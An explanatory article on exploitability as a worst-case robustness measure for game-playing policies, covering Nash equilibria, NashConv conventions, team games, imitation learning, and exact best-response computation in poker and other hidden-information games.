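# Exploitability as a measure of robustness in multi-agent and team games

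## Games, hidden information and best responses

Exploitability is how much a fixed policy for playing a game loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. Researchers in game theory and artificial intelligence use it as the standard measure of worst-case robustness, because a program can win most of its matches and still have a weakness that lets the right opponent beat it consistently. Computer poker researchers did much of the early work on calculating it, and later papers have applied it to chess and Go programs and to team games such as simulated football. The measure rests on a few older ideas from game theory, which poker illustrates well because each player holds cards that the others cannot see.

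### The game tree and what a player can see

Game theorists draw a game as a tree. Each node is a point that the game can reach, each branch leaving it is something that can happen next, and each leaf is an ending with a payoff for every player. Theorists model dice and shuffled cards by adding a player called chance, which picks its branches with fixed probabilities. A history is the path from the root to a node, including every card and bet along the way.

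Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, is small enough to remember in full. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the opponent calls or folds. After a check, the opponent can also check, which ends the betting, or bet one chip, in which case the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player therefore wins or loses two chips when someone calls a bet, and one chip otherwise.

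A player who holds the queen does not know whether the opponent has the jack or the king. The game tree has a separate node for each of those deals, but the player cannot tell the nodes apart and so cannot act differently at them. Nodes that look the same to the player who must act form an information set. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) count 12 information sets in Kuhn poker. The game they study, two-player limit Texas hold'em, is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. It has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ possible states but only 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, because so many states look the same to the player who must act. In chess and Go nothing is hidden, so every information set contains a single position.

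A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action at each information set. Much of the literature says "strategy" and means the same thing. A pure policy picks one action with certainty everywhere, while most good poker policies randomise. Once both players have fixed their policies, every ending z has a definite probability, and player 1's expected payoff is the average over endings:

u₁ = Σ p(z) · x₁(z) · x₂(z) · u₁(z)

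This notation follows *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Here p(z) is the probability that chance makes the moves leading to the ending z, x₁(z) and x₂(z) are the probabilities that each player takes the actions leading there, and u₁(z) is player 1's payoff at z. The formula is linear in each player's probabilities, so a policy that mixes several complete plans earns the average of their payoffs, which is never more than the best plan's payoff.

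### Best responses and the value of a game

A game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs add up to zero at every ending, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. A best response is a policy that earns as much as possible against the other players' fixed policies. By the averaging argument just given, at least one best response is always a pure policy, even when the other players' policies are random.

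In Kuhn poker, the first player's best response can depend on how often the second player bluffs. Suppose the first player holds the queen and checks, and the second player bets. The second player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack with probability b. If the first player folds, they lose one chip. If they call, they win two chips against the jack and lose two against the king. The second player was equally likely to be dealt either card, so after a bet the probability that they hold the jack is b/(1 + b), and calling earns −2(1 − b)/(1 + b) on average. This is better than the −1 from folding only when b is above 1/3. The best response to a player who never bluffs is therefore to fold every time. If the second player always bluffs, the first player should call every time, which breaks even on average instead of losing a chip. At b = 1/3, the bluffing rate in the second player's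 equilibrium policy, calling and folding both earn −1 on average, so the first player gains nothing from knowing how often the second player bluffs.

The value of calling in this example depends on what the opponent would have done with a card he may not be holding, whereas the right move in chess depends only on the position. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, identify dependence on what players would have done in other circumstances as the reason hidden information makes decisions hard to evaluate.

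A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game it coincides with a second idea, the minimax solution:

max over π₁ of [min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂)] = min over π₂ of [max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂)] = v*

On the left, player 1 commits to a policy π₁ first, and player 2 responds with the policy that hurts player 1 most. On the right, player 2 commits first. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order makes no difference when both players can randomise, so both sides equal the same number v*, the value of the game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that the equality holds with or without hidden information.

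At an equilibrium, player 2 cannot gain by changing policy. In a zero-sum game, player 2 gains only if player 1's payoff falls, so no policy of player 2 can push player 1 below v*, even one designed with full knowledge of player 1's policy. This guarantee makes equilibrium policies attractive because player 1 doesn't need to predict how the opponent will play.

An equilibrium strategy guarantees an expected payoff of at least v*, which may be below zero. The first player in Kuhn poker loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand at equilibrium, because acting first is a disadvantage. Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer has an advantage in two-player limit hold'em. If the players alternate seats, the advantage cancels out and an equilibrium player cannot lose in expectation.

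The guarantee also doesn't ensure large winnings. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, point out that in rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move a third of the time cannot lose on average, but cannot win on average either, even against someone who always plays rock. In more complex games, an opponent does lose by making mistakes against an equilibrium policy. A player who departs from equilibrium to exploit those mistakes further usually loses the guarantee, since the opponent may change strategy too.

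In rock-paper-scissors, every policy earns zero on average against the equilibrium policy, so always playing rock is a best response to it. But always playing rock loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper. A good result against an equilibrium player is therefore no evidence that a policy is hard to exploit.

With three or more independent players, the argument fails at its second step, because an opponent can gain from a change without hurting player 1, or hurt player 1 without losing anything. The players may also choose different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm describe the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many, so players who each compute one separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum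 games, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

### Teams as players who forget

In a two-team zero-sum game, teammates all receive the same reward, and the two teams' rewards are opposite. Examples include bridge and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" play against one "landlord". *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the setting for games that unfold in time steps, such as simulated football, where each player sees only a local observation and both teams act simultaneously. In the version that Carminati and colleagues study, teammates may talk freely before the game, but during play they can communicate only through legal moves, which opponents may see.

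Teammates want exactly the same thing, but treating a team as one player and reusing the two-player theory runs into a problem with memory. Ordinary poker theory assumes that each player has perfect recall, meaning she never forgets anything she has seen or done. In the game tree, any two histories in one of her information sets must contain the same sequence of her own earlier information sets and actions. Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall a player who randomises separately at each decision can reproduce anything she could achieve by drawing a complete plan at random before the game, so nothing is lost by writing a policy as a list of action probabilities for each information set.

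A team merged into a single player generally lacks perfect recall. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) gives a small example in which two teammates, Alice and Bob, each choose a side of a coin after the roll of a three-faced die marked 0, 1 and 2. They win on an even number if the coins match and on an odd number if the coins differ. In one variant, Alice can tell a 2 from the other faces, while Bob sees nothing. A single player making both choices would know whether the die shows 2 at the first choice but forget it by the second. Forgetting does no harm in this game, because choosing heads twice wins on two faces out of three, and no plan does better in any of the paper's variants.

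Randomising independently can hurt a team when an opponent hears what the teammates tell each other. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, and shows it only to the first teammate, who then publicly announces a 0 or a 1. The second teammate and the opponent each guess the bit. The team gets 1 if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong, and −1 otherwise. If the teammates randomise independently, any hint that helps the second teammate helps the opponent just as much, and the best they can guarantee is a win one time in four, for an average payoff of −1/2. They do better if they secretly flip a coin before the game and agree that the first teammate will announce the true bit on heads and the false one on tails. The second teammate can then always work out the bit, while the opponent learns nothing from the announcement and is right half the time, so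 the team's average payoff rises to 0.

If this team is treated as a single player, that player knows the bit when it announces but has forgotten it when it guesses. Kuhn's equivalence fails because choosing a complete plan at random achieves something that randomising separately at each decision cannot. The team's guarantee therefore depends on how it randomises. It is given by the team maxmin equilibrium (TME) when teammates randomise independently and by the correlated team maxmin equilibrium (TMECor) when they share a random plan.

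Some kinds of forgetting are harder to handle than others. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) distinguishes a teammate's hidden action from a teammate's private information. If Bob didn't see what Alice did, he can work it out from a plan they agreed on in advance, and an analyst can often treat her action as visible to him. But if chance dealt Alice a private card, Bob can't learn what it was from any agreement made before the deal. The paper considers private information the most complex case.

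Carminati and colleagues make the correspondence exact with what they call the coordinator game, which keeps the original tree and gives all of a team's information sets to one coordinator. Conversely, giving each of a forgetful player's information sets to a different teammate turns her into a team. Merging also matters for the choice of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium among the individual players, no player can gain by changing policy alone, but two teammates might still gain by changing together. An equilibrium of the merged game rules this out, because the joint change is a single change of policy for the coordinator.

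### Learning by playing

Working out policies by hand is rarely practical in game trees with 10¹⁴ or more decision points. Reinforcement learning instead trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to choose the actions that earned more reward. The standard methods assume that the environment follows stable rules. This assumption fails if an opponent is also learning, but it holds if the opponent's policy is fixed, because the learner can then treat the opponent as another source of chance. Fixing every opponent's policy therefore turns a game into an ordinary learning problem, and Timbers and colleagues build on the fact that the optimal policy in that problem is exactly a best response. When the fixed opponent is a team, the players on the other side still have to learn to cooperate, but the policies they face don't change,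 as Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fictitious Cross-Play*. In self-play, the program instead plays against copies of itself, usually starting from random moves, so its opponent improves at the same rate as it does.

Self-play has produced very strong programs. Sokota and colleagues combined it with search during play to build a program for the board wargame Stratego, which beat the most decorated human player by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Training cost a few thousand dollars. However, strong play does not guarantee low exploitability. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that in games with hidden information, plain self-play can cycle and end in policies that are easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that leans towards rock learns to play paper against itself, then scissors, then rock again. Some algorithms avoid this problem by averaging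 their policies over the whole course of training, and in two-player zero-sum games that average provably approaches an equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues instead damp the cycles by coordinating the size of each update with a penalty that stabilizes the policy.

The situation is worse for teams. Xu and colleagues constructed a simple two-team game in which a broad class of self-play methods will, with high probability, settle on a joint policy that an opposing team can exploit, even though no teammate can improve it alone. This class includes several methods with convergence proofs for two players.

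## What exploitability measures and what it leaves out

To say how exploitable a policy is, researchers start with each player's incentive to deviate. This is the amount a player would gain by switching to a best response while everyone else's policy stays the same. Let π be the full set of policies, one per player, π₋ᵢ the policies of everyone except player i, and bᵢ a best response to π₋ᵢ. Then

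δᵢ(π) = uᵢ(bᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)

The incentive is never negative, because keeping the current policy is always an option. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games and learning algorithms, adds up the incentives to get a quantity called NashConv and divides by the number of players n to get exploitability:

NashConv(π) = δ₁(π) + … + δₙ(π)

Exploitability(π) = NashConv(π) / n

Both are zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium.

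In a two-player zero-sum game the formula gets simpler. The current payoffs u₁(π) and u₂(π) add up to zero, so they cancel in the sum:

NashConv(π) = u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂)

Computing exploitability requires only the payoff that a best response earns against each policy. In a zero-sum game, exploitability is the sum of these payoffs. If the players' payoffs always add up to some other constant k, as in chess with one point for a win and half a point for a draw, exploitability is the sum minus k.

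NashConv can also be interpreted as the sum of two shortfalls. In an early version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues measure how far each policy falls below the value of the game against its worst opponent. Adding the two shortfalls gives NashConv, because one player's value is the negative of the other's and the two cancel. Each policy's shortfall doesn't depend on the policy it is paired with. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) call this shortfall the exploitability of the single policy.

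### A worked example and some conflicting conventions

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock with probability 1/2 and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an average of 1/4. Always playing rock would earn 0 and always playing scissors −1/4, so paper is the best response. If both players use the rock-heavy policy, each earns 0 and could gain 1/4 by switching to paper. NashConv is therefore 1/2 and exploitability is 1/4.

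Papers disagree about which of these numbers to call exploitability. Timbers and colleagues average over the players, as does *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) leaves the sum undivided, and *ApproxED* (2023) treats "exploitability" and "NashConv" as two names for one quantity. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, takes the largest incentive to deviate instead of the sum or the average. The three conventions give different results for simple pairs of rock-paper-scissors policies:

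| Player 1 against player 2 | Incentives to deviate | Sum (NashConv) | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-heavy against rock-heavy | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Rock-heavy against uniform | 0 and 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Always rock against always paper | 2 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A reader who mistakes a sum across players for an average will think a two-player policy is twice as exploitable as it is. Poker papers also sometimes use a different unit, thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) describes an attempt to reproduce published results, which required choosing one definition of exploitability before comparing them.

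The choice between the sum and the maximum also affects algorithms that try to minimise the measure directly. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker with five cards, Ganzfried ran the same descent method on both. Minimising the sum reduced the maximum to 0.0016, while minimising the maximum directly reduced it only to 0.0236. The sum changes more smoothly as the policies change, so each step gives better information about how to adjust them next.

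### What the number guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, suppose player 1 fixes a policy π₁ whose own exploitability is e. Then for every policy π₂ of the opponent,

u₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ v₁* − e

where v₁* is the value of the game to player 1. This is the equilibrium guarantee lowered by e, and it likewise holds against an opponent who knows the policy. If a program alternates seats, the two values cancel, and exploitability in the averaged sense is simply the most that any opponent can win from it per game on average.

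The bound applies to the average over many games, so a single match can go much worse. The opponent may know the policy, but not the hidden cards or the outcome of a random choice before it happens. Timbers and colleagues account for this when they search for best responses, because a search that used the real cards would give the opponent information that no legal policy can use. The bound also covers only the evaluated policy, and a program that keeps learning afterwards or searches for less time on each move is playing a different one.

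### Win rates and ratings

Most people judge game programs by match results. The Elo system, used in chess, turns these results into one rating per player, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score between them. These ratings cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and they also depend on who else is playing. Suppose half the field in a rock-paper-scissors tournament always plays rock, a quarter always plays paper and a quarter always plays scissors. A newcomer who always plays paper averages 1/4 per game and ranks above a newcomer who randomises uniformly, who averages 0. But the paper player has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, and the uniform player has an exploitability of 0.

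Timbers and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in Leduc poker, a small game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in one chip and receives one private card, with one round of betting before a public card appears and another after. They trained an agent for 100,000 hands with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It then lost an average of 0.72 per hand over 1,024 hands against a policy from CFR+, an algorithm that approximates equilibrium play. The agent's NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who picks every action at random, even though its average loss against CFR+ suggests some grasp of the game.

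NashConv adds up both seats, so a best response would win about 2.39 per hand from the A2C agent, more than three times what CFR+ won. The CFR+ strategy limits its own losses and gains from the opponent's mistakes without targeting them. How much the match result understates the A2C agent's weakness varies by game. The result was much closer to the worst case in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, where CFR+ won 0.655 per game from an A2C agent and a best response would have won about 0.79.

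These agents were weak, and Timbers and colleagues had no reason to expect better from A2C in games with hidden information. Their results are not enough reason to dismiss policy gradient methods, the family that includes A2C. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) computed exact exploitability in five large games over more than 7,000 training runs, and found that generic policy gradient methods did at least as well as learning algorithms designed specifically for hidden information.

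Head-to-head matches and exploitability can also rank two programs in opposite orders. Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of the self-play program AlphaZero to play Go. One won 23.25% of its games against the other, which corresponds to a rating 207 Elo points lower. They then trained an exploiter against each version, which won about 20% of its games against the lower-rated version and about 40% against the higher-rated one. Because a trained exploiter can miss weaknesses, these figures are lower bounds, and a better exploiter might reverse the order.

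Match results are still the usual measure in large games, where traversing the whole game tree is impractical. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact exploitability for games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc poker, but uses head-to-head results for larger ones. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports exploitability for Kuhn and Leduc poker, but evaluates agents in two-player Texas hold'em and six other games by playing them against a fixed, previously trained opponent. An agent's score against that opponent does not limit how much a different opponent could win against it.

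### Equal scores for unequal players

Exploitability depends only on the best response, so it doesn't measure how hard that response is to find. A strong chess program that always plays the same moves and has a single losing line gets the worst possible score, because an opponent who knows the line wins every game. A program that always resigns gets the same score. Timbers and colleagues use this comparison to argue that exploitability alone is an incomplete measure of strength.

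Timbers and colleagues found that two policies in Leduc poker had almost the same exploitability, though one was harder to learn to beat. A policy from only seven iterations of CFR+ had an exploitability of 1.01, and a policy of always folding had an exploitability of 1, but an exploiter took longer to learn how to beat the CFR+ policy. They therefore suggest reporting the exploiter's progress during training as well as its final score. Always folding is a very poor way to play poker, but it was less exploitable than the A2C agent, whose exploitability was about 2.39, because it limits losses to one chip per hand.

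Exploitability also doesn't measure how much a strategy wins from weak opponents. Caen and colleagues built 12 Leduc opponents by distorting an equilibrium policy. The most exploitable was a "maniac" that raised far too often and could lose 1.26 big blinds per hand to a best response. Across 9,000 hands, equilibrium play won only 0.018 big blinds per hand from it. StratFormer, a program they trained to recognise and exploit an opponent's habits, won 0.839. Across all 12 opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 more per hand than equilibrium play, although it did worse against four of them.

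Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer as retaining "near-equilibrium safety" because it did only 0.050 per hand worse than the equilibrium policy when the opponent played the equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) likewise reports that its poker program exploits weak play without doing worse against equilibrium opponents. These results are weak evidence of safety, since even a highly exploitable policy can break even against equilibrium play, as always playing rock does in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent that targets the adaptation would be more dangerous to an adaptive program. It might do this by betting and raising recklessly for a few hundred hands and then changing style.

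### More than two players

With three or more players, NashConv still measures how far a set of policies is from a Nash equilibrium, but it no longer bounds how much a player can lose. For example, suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays one chip to each of the others. Everyone choosing heads is a Nash equilibrium with zero exploitability, because anyone who switches alone loses two chips. But if two players switch to tails together, each gains a chip and the third loses two.

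Everyone flipping a fair coin is also an equilibrium with zero exploitability. In this equilibrium, two opponents can take at most one chip per game on average from the third player, because the coin lands on the side they chose half the time. The other equilibrium has the same exploitability but exposes a player to twice the loss. Exploitability doesn't reflect this difference because it lets only one player deviate at a time, a restriction that also matters when the opponents are a team.

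*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) measures exploitability in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players need allies to win. One exploiter plays with six copies of the policy under test. The strongest exploiters won 48% of their games, whereas a seventh copy of the policy would win about one in seven. Training did little to reduce this figure, but it did reduce "few-shot exploitability", in which the exploiter gets only a few samples of the policy's behaviour to respond to.

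Agents could achieve low few-shot exploitability without being good at Diplomacy. Seven copies of an agent could play moves agreed in advance and unite against any player that departs from them. This would also work against an exact best response, because the deviating player would still face six cooperating copies. A single copy would not have this protection in a game with six unfamiliar players.

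Exploitability also leaves out faults within a team. It assumes that every teammate follows the team's policy, but hardware can fail and an attacker can take control of one agent. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, treat this as a separate problem with its own measure. They take the best result the remaining agents could have achieved given the faulty agent's behaviour, subtract what they did achieve, and average over the possible faults, weighted by their probability. They also argue that preparing only for the most damaging fault can leave a team poorly prepared for others, since a broken robot may behave differently from one controlled by an attacker.

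### Why copying experts may not be enough

Some programs learn by imitating recorded games instead of by collecting rewards. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that a close copy of the experts is not guaranteed to be hard to exploit, even if the experts play a Nash equilibrium, which has zero exploitability. Their games move through a series of states, and all players act at once and receive rewards at each step. A discount factor γ makes each step count for γ times as much as the one before, so total payoffs can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). They measure exploitability as the largest incentive to deviate and call it the Nash gap.

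A learner that copies expert play perfectly can still respond badly in states the experts never visit, and an opponent can steer the game into those states. At equilibrium, players often avoid a line of play because the others would punish it, so recordings of their games contain no examples of the punishment. Bergerault and colleagues adapt an earlier example in which perfect imitation leaves a Nash gap proportional to 1/(1 − γ), the same order as the largest possible gap. Collections of grandmaster chess games similarly contain few examples of how to refute moves that no grandmaster would play.

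Even if every state is visited, a learner that matches only how often the experts reach each state can have a large Nash gap. Bergerault and colleagues construct a three-state game in which two cooperating experts always choose the same action as each other. A learned pair that always chooses different actions visits the states equally often, but earns −1 per step instead of an average of 2/3. One player could restore the experts' reward by switching actions, so the Nash gap is at least (5/3)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is about 167 out of a possible 200.

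The Nash gap disappears if the experts visit every state and the learner matches the frequency of every action in every state, because the learner has then recovered the experts' policy exactly. Real learners make small errors, and a small error can completely change an opponent's best response. A learner can choose entirely wrong actions in a state the experts rarely reach with almost no effect on its average error, but an opponent can deliberately go there. Average error is therefore a poor guide to exploitability, although it limits how much the players lose when nobody deviates. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that calculating the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given imitation error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

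The Nash gap has a useful bound when each expert's policy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response whatever the other players do. With n players and an average copying error of ε, the gap is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)². For two players and γ = 0.99, this bound guarantees a gap of at most 1 only if the error is no more than 0.000025. Many competitive games also have no dominant policies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best move depends on what the opponent plays.

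## Computing exploitability exactly

In a small game, a computer can calculate a policy's exploitability exactly without simulating play. It needs only the rules and the probability the policy gives each action at every information set. The method below works for two players with perfect recall.

### Finding a best response from the leaves up

Suppose player 2 has a fixed policy and player 1 wants a best response to it.

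1. Give every ending z the weight p(z) · x₂(z), which is the probability that chance and player 2 make the moves leading there, and multiply it by player 1's payoff. Player 1's own moves don't affect the weight, because the calculation has yet to choose them.
2. Go to the information sets where player 1 makes a final decision. For each action, add up the weighted payoffs of all the endings that can follow it, across every history in the information set. Keep the action with the highest total.
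3. Work back towards the root. The total for an earlier action is the sum of the totals for the information sets and endings that can come next. Again, keep the best action at each information set.
4. The total at the root is the average payoff of a best response. Swapping the players' roles and repeating the calculation gives the other payoff needed for exploitability.

Perfect recall makes it safe to solve the later decisions first. All the histories in one of player 1's information sets contain the same earlier moves by player 1, so changing how often player 1 makes those moves scales every action's total equally and can't change which action is best. A team merged into one player with imperfect recall lacks this property, which is one reason the worst case is harder to compute in team games.

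For example, suppose the second player in Kuhn poker always bets after a check and always calls a bet. The first player can reach a showdown for two chips, either by betting or by checking and calling, or can lose one chip by checking and folding. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6 and the second player's moves are certain, so every weight is 1/6.

| First player's card | Total for a showdown | Total for folding | Best total |
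|---|---|---|---|
| King | 2/6 + 2/6 = 2/3 | −1/6 − 1/6 = −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Queen | 2/6 − 2/6 = 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Jack | −2/6 − 2/6 = −2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The first player's best response earns an average of 2 chips with the king, 0 with the queen and −1 with the jack. Each card is dealt a third of the time, so the best response earns 1/3 of a chip per hand. At equilibrium the first player would lose 1/18 of a chip per hand, so against a best response the second player's policy does 1/3 + 1/18 = 7/18 of a chip per hand worse than an equilibrium policy would.

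The first player must make the same choice with the queen whether the opponent holds the jack or the king. A player who could see the hidden card would fold against the king and go to a showdown against the jack. This would raise the queen's total from 0 to 1/6 and the average payoff from 1/3 to 1/2. A program that chose the best action at each node of the tree, instead of at each information set, would therefore overstate the exploitability.

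Exploitability for a pair of policies also requires the second player's best response. If the first player always bets, the second player's best response is to call with the king or queen and fold the jack, which again earns 1/3 on average. NashConv is therefore 2/3 and exploitability is 1/3. The first player's policy loses 1/3 − 1/18 = 5/18 more than optimal play would, and the two shortfalls, 7/18 and 5/18, add up to the NashConv of 2/3.

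The weights matter more when the fixed policy randomises. In the earlier example, where the second player bluffs with the jack with probability b, the weight of the queen-against-jack deal falls to b/6 after a bet. Comparing the weighted totals for calling and folding gives the same threshold of 1/3. Replacing the weights with the probabilities that the opponent holds each card would divide both totals by the same number, so it would not change the comparison.

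### Why size is the obstacle

The standard calculation visits each state of the game once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. This is fast for Kuhn poker but infeasible for many games people play. Timbers and colleagues estimate that two-player limit Texas hold'em has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, no-limit hold'em 10¹⁶⁰ and Go 10¹⁷⁰. The calculation can skip any branch that the fixed policy never enters, because that branch has zero weight, but in the worst case it must cover the full tree.

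For years, computing exploitability exactly seemed infeasible even for limit hold'em. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) count 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, about three times Bowling and colleagues' figure. Visiting them all would take ten years at three billion states per second. Poker researchers therefore compared programs in tournaments, and for no-limit hold'em they later used shortcuts such as local best response, which looks only a short way ahead.

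### How limit hold'em became feasible

Johanson and colleagues cut the calculation to about a day without approximating anything, mainly by traversing a tree of public states instead of the full game tree. A public state is everything known to an observer who sees no private cards, which in poker means the bets and the face-up cards. In Kuhn poker, the public tree has only nine nodes, one for each betting sequence including the empty one, while the full tree repeats those nine for each of the six deals.

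At each public state, the program passes down a list of the opponent's probabilities of reaching that state with each possible hand. It returns a list of values, one for each hand the responder might hold. The program picks the best action separately for each of these hands, so the responder's choices still depend only on their own hand.

This saves work because the opponent can't see the responder's cards either, so the same list of probabilities applies to all the responder's hands. A player in Texas hold'em can have up to 1,326 hands at one public state, and the conventional method looks up the opponent's policy again for each one. These lookups can be slow when the policy takes up many gigabytes on disk. Johanson and colleagues estimate that the public tree made the calculation about 110 times faster.

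They also found a quicker way to score showdowns. Comparing each of n hands with each of n opposing hands takes about n² steps. If the program sorts the hands by strength, it can keep running totals of the probability of weaker and stronger opposing hands, which takes about n steps. Two players can't hold the same card, so the program subtracts the opposing hands that contain either of the responder's cards. It then adds back the one hand that contains both, which it subtracted twice. This method made the evaluation 7.7 times faster.

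A third saving is possible because suits are interchangeable until later cards make one of them matter. Treating equivalent deals as one makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller, but this works only if the policy being tested also plays those deals identically. If the three savings multiply, they reduce the work by a factor of about 18,000.

The remaining calculation splits into 24,570 parts, each starting when the first three shared cards appear. The parts are independent, so separate processors can handle them. Each takes about 4.5 minutes, so all of them take 76 days on one processor or just over a day on 72 processors.

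### What the worst case revealed about poker programs

Johanson and colleagues first measured the exploitability of some trivial players, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. It was 750 for a player that always folds, 1,163 for one that always calls and 3,698 for one that always raises. For comparison, a common rule of thumb is that a strong professional aims to win at least 50. The researchers then obtained seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, of which Rockhopper had ranked highest.

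| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | n/a | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

All seven programs were more exploitable than a professional would hope an opponent to be, and the match results gave little indication of how much their exploitability differed. PULPO did only 6 worse than Hyperborean.IRO against Rockhopper, but a best response would win 264 more against PULPO than against Hyperborean.IRO. PULPO nevertheless won the competition's event for taking the most money from the whole field. Unlike the other programs, it did not try to approximate an equilibrium, and its designers accepted greater exploitability in return for larger winnings against weak opponents. Johanson and colleagues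 doubted that an opponent without full knowledge of a program's policy could win as much as these figures.

Limit hold'em was too large to solve directly, so researchers built programs by solving a smaller game, called an abstraction, that groups similar hands and forces the program to play them identically. Earlier work on a toy poker game had found that a finer grouping could produce a much more exploitable policy. Johanson and colleagues found no sign of this problem in limit hold'em. Larger abstractions, which group hands more finely, consistently lowered exploitability for all four grouping methods they tried, although with diminishing returns.

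But solving an abstraction more accurately could make the policy worse in the full game. As the solving algorithm ran, exploitability in the abstract game kept falling, while exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then rose slowly. Measuring only the abstract game would have missed this rise. Johanson and colleagues describe it as a form of overfitting, in which the policy adapts to peculiarities of the abstract game.

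Policies trained on a slightly altered game were also sometimes less exploitable in the real one. Polaris, a program that played against humans in 2008, included policies trained with altered payoffs to make them more aggressive. One of them, trained as if every win paid 7% extra, was exploitable for 227 in the real game, compared with 235 for a policy trained in the same abstraction with the correct payoffs. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may have hidden some of the errors caused by grouping hands, but they didn't establish the cause.

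Researchers still use exact best responses to judge abstractions. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) solves a simplified poker game and converts the solution into a policy for the original game. It then computes a best response to that policy in the original game, where the opponent can tell apart all the hands that the abstraction grouped together.

### Exact computation in 2025 and 2026

For a long time, researchers training neural networks to play games with hidden information had few exact benchmarks beyond very small games. Rudolph and colleagues list 24 earlier papers, most of which used Leduc poker. The largest game for which any of them reported exact exploitability was a version of Liar's Dice with 24,576 information sets.

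Success in such small games may also be weak evidence of success in larger ones. A learner in Leduc poker visits the same few information sets repeatedly and needs very precise probabilities at each, whereas a learner in a large game must play well in situations it never encountered in training. Rudolph and colleagues therefore released exp-a-spiel, a software library that computes exact exploitability for five larger games.

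In one of these, Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, the players make rising claims about all the dice but see only their own. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose again in the classical versions but loses the turn in the "abrupt" ones. Rudolph and colleagues timed a best-response calculation on a 24-core processor with 256 GB of memory:

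| Game | Information sets | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 236 million | 11 s |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 19.9 billion | 27 s |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion | 27 s |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 6.1 million | 19.1 billion | 47 s |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion | 47 s |

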